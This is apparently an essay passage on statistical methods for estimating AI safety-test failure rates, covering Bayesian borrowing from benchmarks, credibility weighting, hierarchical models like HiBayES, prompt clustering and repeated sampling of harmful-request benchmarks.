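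In an example from Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, the developers of a children's treatment want to show that more than 20% of patients respond. With 40 children and no borrowing, they need 13 responders, and the false-positive rate is 4.3%. If they borrow from the adults, they need 12 with an exponent of 0.5, a robust mixture or a hierarchical model, and 11 with the data-chosen exponent. Binomial calculations show that lowering the requirement from 13 to 12 to 11 raises the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 8.8% to 16%. If 30% of children truly respond, as the adults did, it also raises the power from 42% to 56% to 69%. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues made each method stricter to bring the false-positive rate back below 5%, every method required 13 responders again.

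The same trade-off applies to AI systems. Suppose the developer approves its system when the posterior gives at least a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 10%. The number of failures the developer can accept in 60 tests then depends on the prior.

| Prior | Most failures allowed | Chance of approving a system that fails 2% | Chance of approving a system that fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 88% | 5% |
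| 80% group, 20% flat | 4 | 99% | 27% |
| Group only | 14 | over 99% | over 99% |

With the group prior alone, the rule would approve a system that had failed 14 of 60 tests, or 23%. With the mixture, the rule would reject that system, but it would approve systems that fail 10% of the time about five times as often as it would with the flat prior. If a regulator insisted on the original 5% approval rate for such systems, the developer would have to go back to allowing 2 failures, and the shared benchmark would have no effect on the decision.

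### Arguments for borrowing anyway

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that trials with good outside data should give up strict control of false positives rather than stop borrowing. They reason that the false-positive rate describes what would happen in the worst permitted case, but a trial has only one true response rate. If the outside data are reliable, borrowing makes the actual decision more likely to be right.

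The 27% applies to a system with a failure rate of exactly 10%. If the mixture prior correctly describes the systems that come up for testing, most of them fail far less often, and only about 0.2% of those the rule approves would have a true rate above 10%. Whether to rely on the 0.2% or the 27% depends on whether the benchmark's systems and tests resemble the developer's closely enough to trust the prior, which is hard to establish from 60 tests.

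Some researchers accept the extra false positives. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, describes a plan to strengthen TIGRIS, a new trial of a blood-filtering treatment, with data from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. It acknowledges that if the treatment has no effect, the analysis will find a benefit more than 5% of the time. It also rejects raising the required certainty from 95% to 99%, because that would cancel the gain in power. On this view, a trial that needs strict control of false positives shouldn't use a favourable prior.

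The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is open to discussing such designs with sponsors, according to draft guidance cited by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, which acknowledges that conventional error control limits or removes the benefit of borrowing. A fixed limit on false positives can make analysts borrow less than they think is justified. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in Chinese patients of a drug already tested elsewhere, where the analysts had good scientific reasons to expect similar results. To keep false positives at 20%, they had to set the initial weight on the earlier data at 0.3, as if they thought the results would probably differ.

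One of the two errors may also be more harmful than the other. More false positives may be justified for a drug that treats a rare childhood disease, because the alternative is no treatment. With AI systems, approving an unsafe one is usually the worse error, so there is reason to limit false approvals more strictly than in the medical cases where borrowing has been most popular, at least when the benchmark data make the system look safer. When those data make it look less safe, borrowing reduces false approvals but delays more safe systems.

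### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent methods mostly make borrowing easier to control and explain. In the robust mixture, the initial weight isn't an upper limit. If the new results fit the group well, an initial 0.8 can grow to 0.99, as it does with 1 failure in 60. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, by Wang, Wu and Chen of the FDA (2026), makes the initial weight a maximum by dividing the evidence for the group by its largest possible value. The weight reaches that maximum only when the developer's results match the group as closely as possible. The method also replaces the vague prior with the developer's own data, so nobody has to choose the prior's width. In the conflict example, an initial weight of 0.8 falls to 0.20 and the estimate is 8.8%.

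In a hypothetical children's trial, Wang and colleagues' method needs 64 patients for 90% power, compared with 79 for a standard test. It needs fewer patients because it allows a false-positive rate of 4.9%, while the standard test's is 2.3%. With 64 patients, the method requires 15 responders for success, the same threshold as an ordinary 5% test that uses no outside data. Wang and colleagues note that carefully tuned older mixtures reach the same error rates, and they present the advantage of their method as clearer control.

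Other methods decide whether to borrow before deciding how much. The oldest is test-then-pool, which combines the two sources unless a significance test finds a difference between them. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, point out that when the trial is small, the test seldom finds a difference even if the outside data are biased. Suppose the developer's system truly fails 5% of the time. It then has a 65% chance of failing 3 or fewer of 60 tests. At the 5% significance level, that result wouldn't differ significantly from 20 failures in 1,000 on the benchmark, so the data would be pooled and the estimated failure rate would be at most 2.2%. Lin and colleagues found in simulations of a range of methods that those that gain more from good outside data tend to lose more from bad data.

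Zhou and colleagues worry that existing mixtures borrow too readily, so they replace the significance test with WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data of the same kind. In their demonstration, 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of current controls respond, a difference that isn't significant (p = 0.105). Among earlier controls, 40% responded. Borrowing from them with any of three mixture methods lowers the estimated control rate and makes the treatment's apparent benefit significant. Their method allows a mixture only if full borrowing scores better on WAIC than no borrowing. In their simulations, adding this check reduced excessive borrowing and made estimates more accurate.

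In the conflict example, the check rules out borrowing, so the estimate is 11.3%, from the flat prior. With the same priors, the check would allow borrowing after 3 failures in 60 but not after 4, so a fourth failure would raise the estimate from 2.9% to 8.1%. A developer near that boundary would have a strong incentive to dispute the judge's verdict on a single response.

Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated pairs of datasets, including pairs in which the same kind of patient faced a different risk in each dataset. In the hardest of those cases, the network's bias was up to five times smaller than the best older method's, and its false-positive rate stayed close to the target. Once trained, it takes about 8 milliseconds per dataset. On the Alzheimer's data mentioned earlier, it recovered the risk in the later group of patients, but Huang and colleagues claim no gain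 in precision there. Developers can rely on the network only for the kinds of disagreement included in its training, so they would need to simulate the ways AI benchmarks and in-house tests differ.

A developer could also discount individual benchmark prompts instead of the whole benchmark. In *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing*, Golchi and Morita (2026) give each outside patient an exponent based on how closely that patient resembles those in the new trial. Because the small exponents of thousands of poor matches can still add up, they suggest dropping the worst matches until the exponents sum to no more than the size of the new trial. Under that limit, 1,000 benchmark tests could count as at most 60. If the retained tests also had a 2% failure rate, the estimate in the conflict example would be at least 6%. Like any reweighting, this method corrects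 only the mix of prompts.

With any of these methods, a developer can calculate how much borrowing its conclusion requires. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) recommends reporting the result without any borrowing and then finding the tipping point at which the conclusion changes. In Wang and colleagues' example, a redesigned asthma trial in adolescents, the adolescents' data alone were not enough to show a benefit, but adding the adult data was. That conclusion needed a final weight of at least 0.476 on the adult data, and the method gave them about 0.50. In the conflict example, suppose the developer needs an estimate below 5% to release its system. To get one from the robust mixture, it would have had to be about 96% sure, before testing, that its system belonged with the group.

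## Whether pooling helps on real model evaluation data

Most of the evidence for dynamic borrowing comes from clinical trials and simulations. With AI evaluations, a researcher can check a pooled estimate fairly easily by hiding most of a large benchmark, making the estimate from what remains, and comparing it with the full result. Some of the best-known studies of pooling skip this check, and nearly all use capability tests rather than safety tests.

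### Bühlmann's formula on benchmark topics

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran this check on a method very close to Bühlmann's. They wanted to know a language model's accuracy on each topic in a benchmark when some topics had only about ten questions. Their estimate for a topic is

estimate = Z × observed accuracy + (1 − Z) × predicted accuracy, with Z = A/(A + σ²)

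Here σ² is the variance in observed accuracy due to the random draw of questions, and A is the average squared difference between each topic's true and predicted accuracy. The prediction replaces the group average and comes from a regression that uses the model's identity, its confidence in its answers and a description of the topic. If the regression predicted the same accuracy for every topic, A would be the between-topic variance and the formula would be Bühlmann's.

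Fogliato and colleagues tested four small open models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, drawing a small sample 1,000 times and treating accuracy on the full dataset as the truth. On average, the weighted estimate had 30% lower squared error than the observed accuracy and 20% lower than the prediction alone. Squared error from chance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to running about 43% more tests, such as 86 instead of 60.

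The intervals were 20% narrower on average, but they had less coverage. Most captured the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. Those figures are averages over topics, so coverage for an unusual topic could be much lower. Pooling also made estimates worse in one case, BIG-bench tasks that required written answers. The regression predicted badly there, and the weighted estimate had a squared error 60% higher than that of the observed accuracy.

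Most of the useful information seems to have come from the same model's results on other topics. Removing the model's identity and its confidence from the regression raised the error most, while removing the topic descriptions hardly changed it. When Fogliato and colleagues analysed each of the four models separately, the method lost only a little of its advantage. Their results are therefore good evidence for borrowing from a model's own results on other tests, but much weaker evidence for borrowing from other developers' models.

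### HiBayES and the t-test

AISI's software package HiBayES fits hierarchical models to evaluation results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The simplest of their models, for one system tested in several domains, is

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ ~ N(μ, σ²)

In domain j, the system answers nⱼ questions and has a probability pⱼ of getting each one right. The domains share a mean μ and a spread σ, which the software estimates along with each pⱼ. The estimate for a domain with few questions therefore moves toward the mean, as it would under Bühlmann's formula.

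Luettgau and colleagues compared this model with a t-test, the standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The t-test also found overwhelming evidence of a difference. Luettgau and colleagues object that the test needs equal numbers of questions in both domains, but only the paired version does. Coding and reasoning questions don't form pairs, and the ordinary two-sample version handles unequal numbers.

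The ordinary formula for a 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, gives 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as HiBayES. Pooling changes very little here because each domain has more than 1,000 questions. The HiBayES paper also warns that conventional error bars are overconfident because they are much narrower than its own intervals, but it compares 95% intervals with single standard errors, which cover only about 68%. In a second comparison, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks, GPT-4o came out better on the same two under both methods.

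The methods differ more on overall accuracy. A plain average of all 8,025 answers is about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning accuracy because there are five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the accuracies in the two domains. This makes sense if the domains matter equally, but if a product receives mostly coding requests, its accuracy in use could be close to 47%.

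The low-data case uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on it, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with 10 repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A standard binomial model fits this pattern poorly because it assumes that most tasks have similar success rates. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own rate, fitted the data better. The developer of an agent could reasonably use one for the same reason. Using the beta-binomial model, Luettgau and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty.

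But the GAIA data contain 11,650 observations in total, so they don't show whether the method works with fewer than 20. To test that, someone would have to discard most of the results and see whether HiBayES could recover the estimates from the rest, as Fogliato and colleagues did for their method.

One of the package's decision rules would be risky for small safety sets. If one system's interval lies inside another's, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose one system fails 3 of 60 tests and another fails 10% of 12,000. The second interval runs from about 9.5% to 10.5%, well inside the first, so the two would count as equivalent under this rule. But with a flat prior, there is about an 87% chance that the first system has the lower failure rate. Its interval is wide because it had only 60 tests, too few to settle which system fails less often.

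### Priors that force pooling

Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread σ between domains. This prior is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, with 95% of the probability on values below about 0.2. They use the same prior for differences between models and between subdomains. A spread of 0.1 on the log-odds scale is only about 1 percentage point around a failure rate of 12%, so the prior assumes that the groups are nearly identical.

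In the coding and reasoning example, the two domains each lie about 0.9 from their midpoint on the log-odds scale, nine times the prior's scale. Thousands of questions were enough to outweigh the prior, but 60 tests wouldn't be. If a developer used this prior for the difference between its system and a group with a known average failure rate of 12%, a result of 3 failures in 60 tests would give an estimate above 11.5%. With a scale of 0.5, which Luettgau and colleagues use for differences between GAIA tasks, the same result would give an estimate of about 9%.

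HiBayES users can catch this problem by simulating results from the prior before looking at the data, a check that Luettgau and colleagues recommend. With a scale of 0.1, the simulated accuracies for two domains would usually fall within about 5 points of each other. Anyone who thought a gap like the 37 points between coding and reasoning was possible would then know to widen the prior. With only two domains, the data can't establish how much domains vary, since Gelman's work on variance priors shows that even a flat prior needs at least three groups.

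Luettgau and colleagues also claim that hierarchical estimates let evaluators generalise with more confidence to new contexts, including real-world deployment. Their data come only from public benchmarks, so they can't test this. The spread among four coding and reasoning benchmarks is evidence of how a model might do on a fifth of the same sort. It is evidence about deployment only if deployment is exchangeable with the benchmarks, which is an untested assumption of the hierarchical model. To test the claim, researchers would need to predict failure rates in actual use and then measure them. Luettgau and colleagues list a related problem, predicting the results of expert attacks from automated tests, as future work.

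### Pooling information about questions

In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues fitted a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In its simplest form, this kind of model calculates the log-odds of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so results from all the language models can help estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty.

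NIST compared three methods of estimating generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all similar questions, on GPQA-Diamond. The estimates were similar, but a simple average gave the widest intervals, an average that used repeated trials of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. An evaluator can get the first improvement by running each question more times, without making any new assumptions.

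Relying on the mixed model's narrower intervals requires assuming that it describes the data correctly, including the shape of the distribution of difficulties. In simulations, where Keller and colleagues knew the true accuracy, the mixed model gave correct estimates. With real benchmarks, nobody knows an AI model's accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the set, so the intervals can't be checked in the same way. Evaluators can test some of the mixed model's assumptions, which they can't do with a simple average, but a developer with 60 tests and only one system would have far less data for checking them than Keller and colleagues had.

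The statistical model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average score doesn't show. The language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables and logical fallacies. Results on the table problems varied more between questions but less between repeated answers to the same question. A developer that saw the table-problem pattern in its safety tests would learn more from writing new tests than from repeating old ones.

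On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the language models. Safety testers who sort their attacks into "basic" and "advanced" groups for pooling could have the same problem. If the labels don't match how systems behave, the attacks in each group won't have similar failure rates.

### Prompts that resemble one another

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in using safety data. The researchers took four sets of attacks from garak, an open-source tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. One set, for example, hides instructions in text that the model has to translate. They ran every prompt 25 times on Mamba and Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters each, which is tiny by current standards.

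The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings into clusters. It assumes all prompts in a cluster have the same probability of success. Because the number of clusters is uncertain, the method averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. Each cluster counts equally toward the overall success rate, however many prompts it contains.

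Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. By that measure, a developer's 60 prompts would count as between 11 and 46 independent ones. Accounting for clustering can also change how two models compare. In one set of attacks, the simple average success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia, but the rates were 26% and 24% after accounting for clustering.

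Llewellyn and colleagues report that clustering reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. They held out a fifth of the data at a time and predicted it from the rest, with every known cluster represented in each fifth. The test therefore measures how well the method predicts new versions of familiar attacks, but not new kinds of attack.

The same limitation makes the intervals too narrow. For Mamba in the example above, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method counts fewer independent tests. The method averages over the clusters in the benchmark as if they were the full set, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about attacks outside those clusters. A developer could use the clusters to count its independent tests, but it should calculate the interval with a different model that treats the clusters as a sample.

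Researchers disagree about whether similar wording is a good basis for pooling. In *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) grouped capability questions in two ways and used one question from each group to predict a model's score. The average error was 21 percentage points when they grouped questions by meaning and 3.5 when they grouped them by which earlier models had answered correctly. Fogliato and colleagues also found topic descriptions to be of little use. Attack sets may be different because they often contain many variations on one known weakness, so prompts with similar wording do test the same thing.

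### Other models as a yardstick

How other models did on a test also affects what a new result on it means. If 90% of models pass a safety test, failing it is a worse sign than failing one that only 20% pass. A plain count, such as 3 failures in 60, doesn't reflect this difference.

In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) build a prior from such records. They chose six OpenAI models as anchors, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and ran each one 10 times on 50 difficult questions. The anchors' success rates ranged from 14% to 82% and divide the scale from 0 to 100% into seven intervals. If a new model falls between two anchors, the method assumes its chance of answering a question correctly is the average of theirs. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the new model belongs in each interval.

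With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, it still gave at least 65% probability to a single interval for the additional models tested, but with 10 or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%. It also distinguished between two models that each answered 65% of the 20 questions correctly, because they got different questions right.

Those percentages are the confidence the method assigns to its placements, and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure how often such placements are right. The method also assumes that all models can be ranked on one scale of ability. But a system might refuse to help with weapons more reliably than any anchor and still leak more personal data than all of them. It would then have no single place in the ranking, and a developer would need separate anchors for each type of harm.

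An earlier version of the same system might be a better anchor than another company's model. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with eight simulated models that each answered 30 questions and then received a small random update. Using results from before the update as a prior made the ranking of the updated models more accurate when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, the prior eventually did harm because it kept pulling the estimates toward the old versions. Because the updates were all small, the simulation doesn't show what happens after a major change, such as the removal of a filter.

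### Predicting a full score from a few items

Another group of methods uses other models' results to avoid running a whole benchmark. The developer runs its system on a small selection of items, and the method predicts the score on the full set. TinyBenchmarks, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, made this approach popular. It relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

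1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, α is how strongly success on the question depends on that ability, and β is how hard the question is. Earlier models' results determine α and β for every question. The new model's answers to a few questions determine its θ, and the formula then predicts its answers to the rest. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), the better version of TinyBenchmarks takes a weighted average of this prediction and a score based on the observed answers, much like a credibility estimate.

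Zhong and colleagues instead use collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products, with models in place of customers and questions in place of products. They run a new model on about 10% of the questions, find the earlier models whose answers were most similar, and use those models' results to predict how the new model would do on the rest.

Simpler methods may do just as well. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. Each method predicted a new model's score from 50 items, and its error was the average distance between the predicted and true scores. With models split at random into "earlier" and "new" groups, the item response method reduced the error by 30% compared with a plain average of 50 random items. An ordinary regression on 50 random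 items reduced it by 37%, and choosing the items strategically instead of at random added little.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao disagree with them about how to select questions. They chose questions that were informative about the total score but didn't duplicate one another, and used a regression that also takes pairs of questions into account. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores more accurately than the older ones, but it performed poorly when there were very few earlier models. A developer that could find only ten comparable systems shouldn't expect similar results.

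### Models unlike those already seen

A random split makes the new models resemble the earlier ones, which favours the prediction methods. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt therefore ran a second test that treated the best-performing models as new and the weaker ones as earlier, as when a company releases a model that is better than its predecessors. In this test, most of the methods did no better than the plain average of 50 random items. Across their experiments, the prediction methods had larger errors for models whose answers were less similar to those of the earlier models. The error of the plain average didn't depend on similarity.

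*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, an anonymous conference submission, also reports that new models often don't follow the pattern of earlier ones as closely as these methods assume. The developer of an unusually safe system is in a similar position to the developers of the best models in the second test. If every earlier system fails between 8% and 20% of a benchmark, a regression has no data on systems with a 1% failure rate.

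One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, still beat the plain average in the second test, though only modestly. It works much like the correction for a biased judge described earlier, with predictions from the other models' results in place of the judge's scores and the new model's actual results on 50 items in place of the human labels. If the new model is very different from the others, the predictions become useless and the method gains little, but the correction keeps them from pulling the estimate far off.

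Zhang, Dorner and Hardt recommend caution when applying the other methods to models that differ a lot from earlier ones. A developer could follow that advice by reporting the plain average next to any prediction.

All of these methods predict the system's score on the rest of the same benchmark. Even a perfect prediction would only save the developer the cost of running the full benchmark, and the developer would still have to decide how relevant that score is to its own setting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a more ambitious method that predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others, in a collection of 133. The method estimates the reliability of each prediction partly from how much different prediction methods disagree.

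### Rare failures

Apart from Llewellyn and colleagues' attack prompts, the only safety-related data in these studies come from ToxiGen, one of Fogliato and colleagues' 12 multiple-choice datasets. In this format, ToxiGen measures whether a model can recognise toxic statements, not whether it writes them. The other studies measured or simulated capabilities such as coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

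Methods that work for capabilities may not work for safety failures, because the failures are much rarer. Zhong and colleagues, for example, prefer questions that about half of the earlier models answer correctly, since those separate the models best. Their method gives an importance score of zero to a test that every earlier system passed, so that test would be among the last selected. If a new system had a dangerous weakness that no other system shared, the selected tests would probably miss it.

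The weighted average can also go wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a developer runs 10 tests for each type of harm and its system truly fails 5% of the time. About 60% of the harm types will show no failures. If the developer estimates σ² from each type's own results, the estimated variance for those types will be zero. Their Z will be 1 and their estimated failure rate 0%, so pooling will have no effect where it is most needed. Using the group's failure rate to calculate the variance avoids this. With a group average of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points, a harm type with no failures in 10 tests gets a Z of 0.13 and an estimated failure rate of 10.4%.

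## Experiments that repeat the same safety tests many times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. The failure rate from a single pass through a set of prompts therefore depends on which prompts the developer chose and which response the model happened to give to each. Several researchers have measured how much the responses vary by running the same safety prompts tens, hundreds or thousands of times.

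### Noise from prompts and noise from outputs

Suppose each prompt has its own probability θ of producing a failure. The between-prompt variance, B, is the variance of θ from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, W, is the average of θ(1 − θ), which measures how much the result on a single prompt changes from run to run. If a developer draws n prompts at random and runs each one r times, the variance of the observed failure rate is

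B/n + W/(nr)

Repeats shrink only W/(nr). Even after endless repeats B/n remains, and only new prompts can reduce it.

In the running example, suppose 6 of the 60 prompts fail half the time and the other 54 never fail, so the average failure rate is 5%. If all similar prompts follow this pattern, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error for new prompts | Standard error for these prompts only |
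|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 60 | 100 | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 600 | 1 | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

Running 60 prompts ten times produces as many responses as running 600 prompts once, but the standard error for new prompts is more than twice as large. The last column matters to a developer that cares only about a fixed list, such as known illegal content.

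Because of output noise, developers can also fool themselves by repeating a test and reporting the best result. In this example, a second pass through the same 60 prompts has an 11% chance of producing 1 failure or none. The best of five passes would be that good 44% of the time, even if the system hadn't changed.

Two passes are enough for a rough estimate of W. Two runs of a prompt disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so we can estimate W as half the share of prompts on which the two passes disagree. Here the passes would disagree on about 3 of the 60 prompts, or 5%, which gives an estimate of 0.025.

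If writing a prompt costs c times as much as running it once, about √(cW/B) runs of each prompt give the most precise result for a given budget. With the values above, that means 11 runs if c is 100, as it might be for a chatbot, and 2 runs if c is 4, as it might be for an agent that is expensive to run.

### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Every model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely word. A model judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

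On average, 24.9% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. With two labels instead of three, the share falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe and 11.4% if it counts as safe.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses, pooled across the four temperatures, 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared single responses with the majority of five at the same temperature, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A benchmark that runs every model at temperature 0 therefore has much less output noise than the pooled rate suggests, but its results may not apply to a product that runs at a higher temperature.

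Output noise affects the verdicts on individual prompts more than the overall failure rate. If 7.5% of single responses differ from the majority, about 66 of the 876 prompts get a minority label on any one pass, but the errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. W can't be above 0.075 however one divides the three labels into safe and unsafe, so output noise adds a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. For a category with only 50 prompts, it could add up to 3.9 points.

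Some categories are also much noisier than others. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm.

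Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt and measures their reliability by majority vote. A developer that wants a failure rate should average the runs instead, because voting hides occasional failures. If a system fails on a prompt 15% of the time, a majority of three runs will fail only 6% of the time.

Part of the variation came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses on all five runs for 154 prompts, yet for 9 of those prompts the judge did not give all five responses the same label. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses and 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses. If the developer's judge were as inconsistent as this one was on the Qwen responses, that could account for most of the 5% disagreement between two passes in the example above. Running the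 judge at temperature 0 would probably remove much of this noise.

### What deeper sampling finds

Three runs can easily miss a prompt that fails only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. At temperature 0, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs (one prompt given to one model) had no failures in three runs. But a prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three times in a row, and three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, the upper bound at 95% confidence.

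Broadwater then ran each prompt up to 100 times. Many prompts that had shown no failures now produced some, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 runs. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Broadwater doesn't say how many of the pairs in the 81.7% later failed.

Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates risk. Few runs do underestimate the share of prompts that can fail, because the share observed to fail can only grow with more runs, but a single run of every prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. A developer that reports "82% of prompts never failed" is therefore much more likely to mislead people than one that reports the average.

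A companion paper on the same four models, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, seems to show a much larger effect. With three runs of each of 90 prompts, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe. With 100 runs of each prompt, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time.

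More repeats can't explain this difference. On the three-run scoring scale, which gives half marks for some failures, the labels from the 100 runs would produce scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Gemma's score fell by 10 points, but random variation in the outputs gives the average of 270 responses a standard error of less than 2 points. The prompts and temperature were the same, so something else must have changed, perhaps the judging. The twofold differences in the other paper are weaker support than they look, because both papers share an author, a method and a set of models.

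Running every prompt 100 times is wasteful if most prompts always give the same result. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen threshold. They give each prompt its own beta prior, update it after every run, and next run the prompt expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two sets of agent tasks, their method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading the runs evenly across prompts. It had little advantage on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because for nearly every request, GPT-4o mini responded the same way on each run.

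Using a separate prior for each prompt can produce badly wrong estimates when there are few runs. Suppose a developer gave each of its 60 prompts a flat prior and ran each one once. The estimated failure rate would be 1/3 for each prompt that the model passed and 2/3 for each that it failed. With 3 failures, the estimated average would be 35%, although only 5% of the runs failed. Hierarchical models avoid this by estimating a common prior from all the prompts. The intervals from Kher and colleagues' method also describe only the prompts in the set, so they leave out B/n.

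### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries a system will receive to get the expected number of failures. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The judge labelled a response to a harmful request as a "non-refusal" if it avoided harmful content but didn't explicitly refuse.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 queries |
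|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful content or non-refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Harmful content, non-refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma has between 2.5 and 11 times as many expected failures as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of failure. A developer that counts gibberish as a failure is measuring quality as well as safety.

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on the runs being independent, although Broadwater describes the calculation as assuming they are. Averages add up even when failures cluster, but clustering makes the actual number less predictable. The calculation does require the test prompts to resemble real queries, and these prompts came from a safety benchmark. If only 1 in 1,000 customer queries were like them, Gemma's 19,504 expected failures would fall to about 20, plus any failures on ordinary queries, which the benchmark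 doesn't measure.

The 9,000 responses also make the estimate look more precise than it is, because they come from only 90 prompts. If all the responses were independent, the 95% interval for Gemma would run from about 18,700 to 20,300 failures per 100,000 queries. If each prompt gave the same result every time, there would be only 90 independent results, and the interval would run from 11,300 to 27,700. The correct width is somewhere between these two. In a separate comparison of temperatures, Broadwater resampled whole prompts instead of single responses, which correctly accounts for the dependence between responses to the same prompt.

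The uncertainty is even larger for a developer with 3 failures in 60 tests. At the observed rate of 5%, it should expect 5,000 failures in 100,000 similar conversations, but the Wilson interval runs from about 1,700 to 13,700. With the earlier credibility estimate of 8.6%, the expected number would be 8,600.

The expected number of very rare failures is also easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query will fail once per million queries on average, but the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is about 63% if failures are independent. A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treats the two as equal.

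### Failures too rare to count directly

Angell and colleagues ran each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times on five small and medium-sized open models. With one run at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 runs at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

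If each request were run 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe responses would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed.

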